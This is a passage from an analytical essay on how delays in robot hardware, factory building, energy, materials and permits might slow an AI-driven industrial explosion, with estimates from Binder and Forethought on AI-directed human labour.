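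The first delay is building new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company could build a robot factory in six to nine months in China with no limit on spending, but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant could take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A large industrial country could find that many workers, so the first expansion of robot production could rely on human labor.

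Most parts are plentiful too. Companies make about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so 10 million humanoids carrying two kilowatt-hours each would use only 1% of that output. A walking robot must still stop to recharge, but a factory robot arm can run from a cable.

The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which trade a motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million a year of the kind used in a humanoid's thighs. Each robot needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else bought any. Reducers don't require the ultraclean factories that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest design has roughly 50 actuators (devices that produce movement)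 in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

Tesla has met several of these obstacles with its humanoid robot, Optimus. Musk said in October 2026 that production had begun on a line designed for a million robots a year, but that it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 a week. He expected to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that each robot has about 10,000 parts, so output depends on the slowest supplier, and that the hands are the hardest part to get right. The robots also need to last longer and handle open-ended tasks better. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), an article on the car news site Electrek, describes similar problems at XPeng and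 Boston Dynamics.

Tesla also needs data to train its robots. Its customers' cars collect driving data, but no customers' robots are doing the same, so the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice. Musk's dates for driverless cars were years too early, so the robots are more likely to arrive behind schedule than ahead of it.

### Whether advanced AI would quickly solve robotics

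People who expect an intelligence explosion often assume that superintelligent AI would solve these problems quickly. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that they seldom say what needs solving. The essay accepts that AI could help with software by designing better learning methods and more realistic simulations. But checking whether a robot has improved at its work requires a robot and a place to test it.

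Even with perfect software, robots would still have poor hands. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but one of the most advanced robot hands can carry only four. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while a hand made by the Chinese company Unitree has 94 sensors. Electric motors also work badly when engineers shrink them to fit a finger. A British government research agency is funding alternatives, including artificial muscles, electronic skin and magnetic gears.

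AI could suggest materials and designs for such parts, but engineers would still have to check whether a new skin survived a month of hard use. If a good design took ten rounds of improvement, each with a month-long test, the work would take at least ten months however fast the AI was. A laboratory could test hundreds of designs at once and so need fewer rounds. According to the essay, AI should therefore reduce the number of physical trials but not eliminate them.

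One reader of the essay replied, much as Patel argues, that a superintelligent AI could operate existing robots by remote control. Binder supports this with historical examples. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has only two rigid fingers on a cable. Factories could also change to suit the machines, for instance by fixing a tool directly to a robot arm so that no hand has to grip it.

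A robot that can't do every human task might still do most of the construction, machining and assembly that industrial growth requires. Binder points out that an automated economy's growth rate wouldn't depend on whether robots could replace doctors or babysitters.

Binder's argument is less convincing about timing. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, since remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is nearly true by definition, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. But an AI would only need to be good at AI research to start a software explosion. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested almost always failed when controlling a robot arm directly, although some were already good at writing software. AI could therefore automate AI research and still be years from replacing the human operator.

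An explosion in software might shorten that wait by producing better ways for robots to learn. Hardware would improve more slowly, but robots could start useful work before their hands were as good as human ones. The claim that AI would quickly solve robotics is therefore most plausible for factory work with simple grippers and least plausible for tasks that need a sensitive, durable hand.

### Directing human workers instead

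During that wait, AI could direct people. This requires no new hardware beyond phones and sensors, so it could begin as soon as AI was good enough at planning and giving advice. Forethought estimates that it could increase physical output about tenfold:

- Better instructions would make the average worker about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
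- Better management would make the average firm about three times as productive, since the best firms already are.
- People who lost office jobs to AI would take up manual work, doubling the number of manual workers.

Multiplying these gives twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. Forethought doesn't say how long this would take, but it does say that AI could in principle start directing people quite quickly if they and their regulators cooperated.

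Tenfold is probably too high. The first two gains overlap, because some firms do better by hiring better workers. Other firms do better because they have better machines, which advice can't supply. A steelworks whose furnaces already run at full capacity can't produce ten times as much steel, however good the instructions its staff get. Moving people from other jobs can't double the number of manual workers in a country where most people are already farmers or laborers. If the three gains were 1.5, 2 and 1.2, output would rise 3.6-fold. Forethought's evidence also comes from differences among existing workers and firms, not from trials in which AI directed a workforce.

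The idea is more convincing for the first new factories. Twenty large robot factories would need tens of thousands of builders, and companies could attract that many with higher pay. AI could help inexperienced workers install equipment correctly and find mistakes before they caused delays. Binder expects the number of people working in factories to rise during the early boom.

People could also do the tasks that robots couldn't, so a factory can benefit from robots that still need a lot of human help. Binder calculates that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people for the rest, because everyone the robots replaced could move to those tasks. In practice, some of those people would lack the skills or live in the wrong place.

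### Energy, materials and permits

An industrial explosion would also need far more electricity. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double after AI could do all cognitive work, then another two to double again. This could limit the chip-production loop even if robots were excellent, since new chips need power. More energy-efficient chips would ease the problem. Binder also finds that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

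Materials look like a less serious limit. Mining makes up about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even if it became five times as expensive, it would take only about 5%. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but electricity could replace much of it. However, this argument considers only cost, and new supply also takes time. A country that badly needs copper this year can't get it from a mine that will open in five years, however much it is willing to pay. Binder's estimates are therefore more reliable for a long period of growth than for the first few years.

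Governments could also refuse permission to build. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed automated factories would soon be much richer than those that didn't. This argument is more persuasive for ordinary factories, which companies could put in many places, than for chip factories. The chip industry depends on specialized suppliers in a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so one government could hold up production everywhere.

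Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating when an industrial explosion might happen, but less helpful when estimating how long people would have to prepare once the AI existed, since those few years might be all the time they had.

### What a lag in robotics would delay

Slow robotics would delay an industrial explosion the most. Suppose capable robots arrived ten years after AI that could do all cognitive work. If output could have doubled every year with robots from the start, it would have grown about a thousandfold by then. AI-directed workers might have increased it tenfold, leaving it 100 times lower, or just under seven years behind. If they increased it only 3.6-fold, it would be about eight years behind. With a lag of three years, a tenfold increase would fully make up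 for the missing robots, and a 3.6-fold increase would leave output about 14 months behind. These figures probably exaggerate the delay, since Binder doesn't expect output to double yearly at the start even with capable robots.

A lag in robotics would affect chip production less at first, because people already build chip factories and each takes years with or without a shortage of robots. Better robots would matter when companies wanted to build more factories at once than the available specialists could handle. If the lag were long, chip production could then grow only as fast as companies could train people, perhaps for as long as the lag lasted.

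The chip-technology loop could run without better robots. Engineers would need many months to test new designs and adapt existing factories, but slow progress in robot hands wouldn't add to that time.

The software loop doesn't need robots either, so a lag in robotics couldn't delay its start, though it could affect how long the loop continued. If software progress slowed for lack of computing power, existing factories could first make chips with better designs. The explosion would depend on building more factories only if those chips were not enough, and even then people could build the first new ones.
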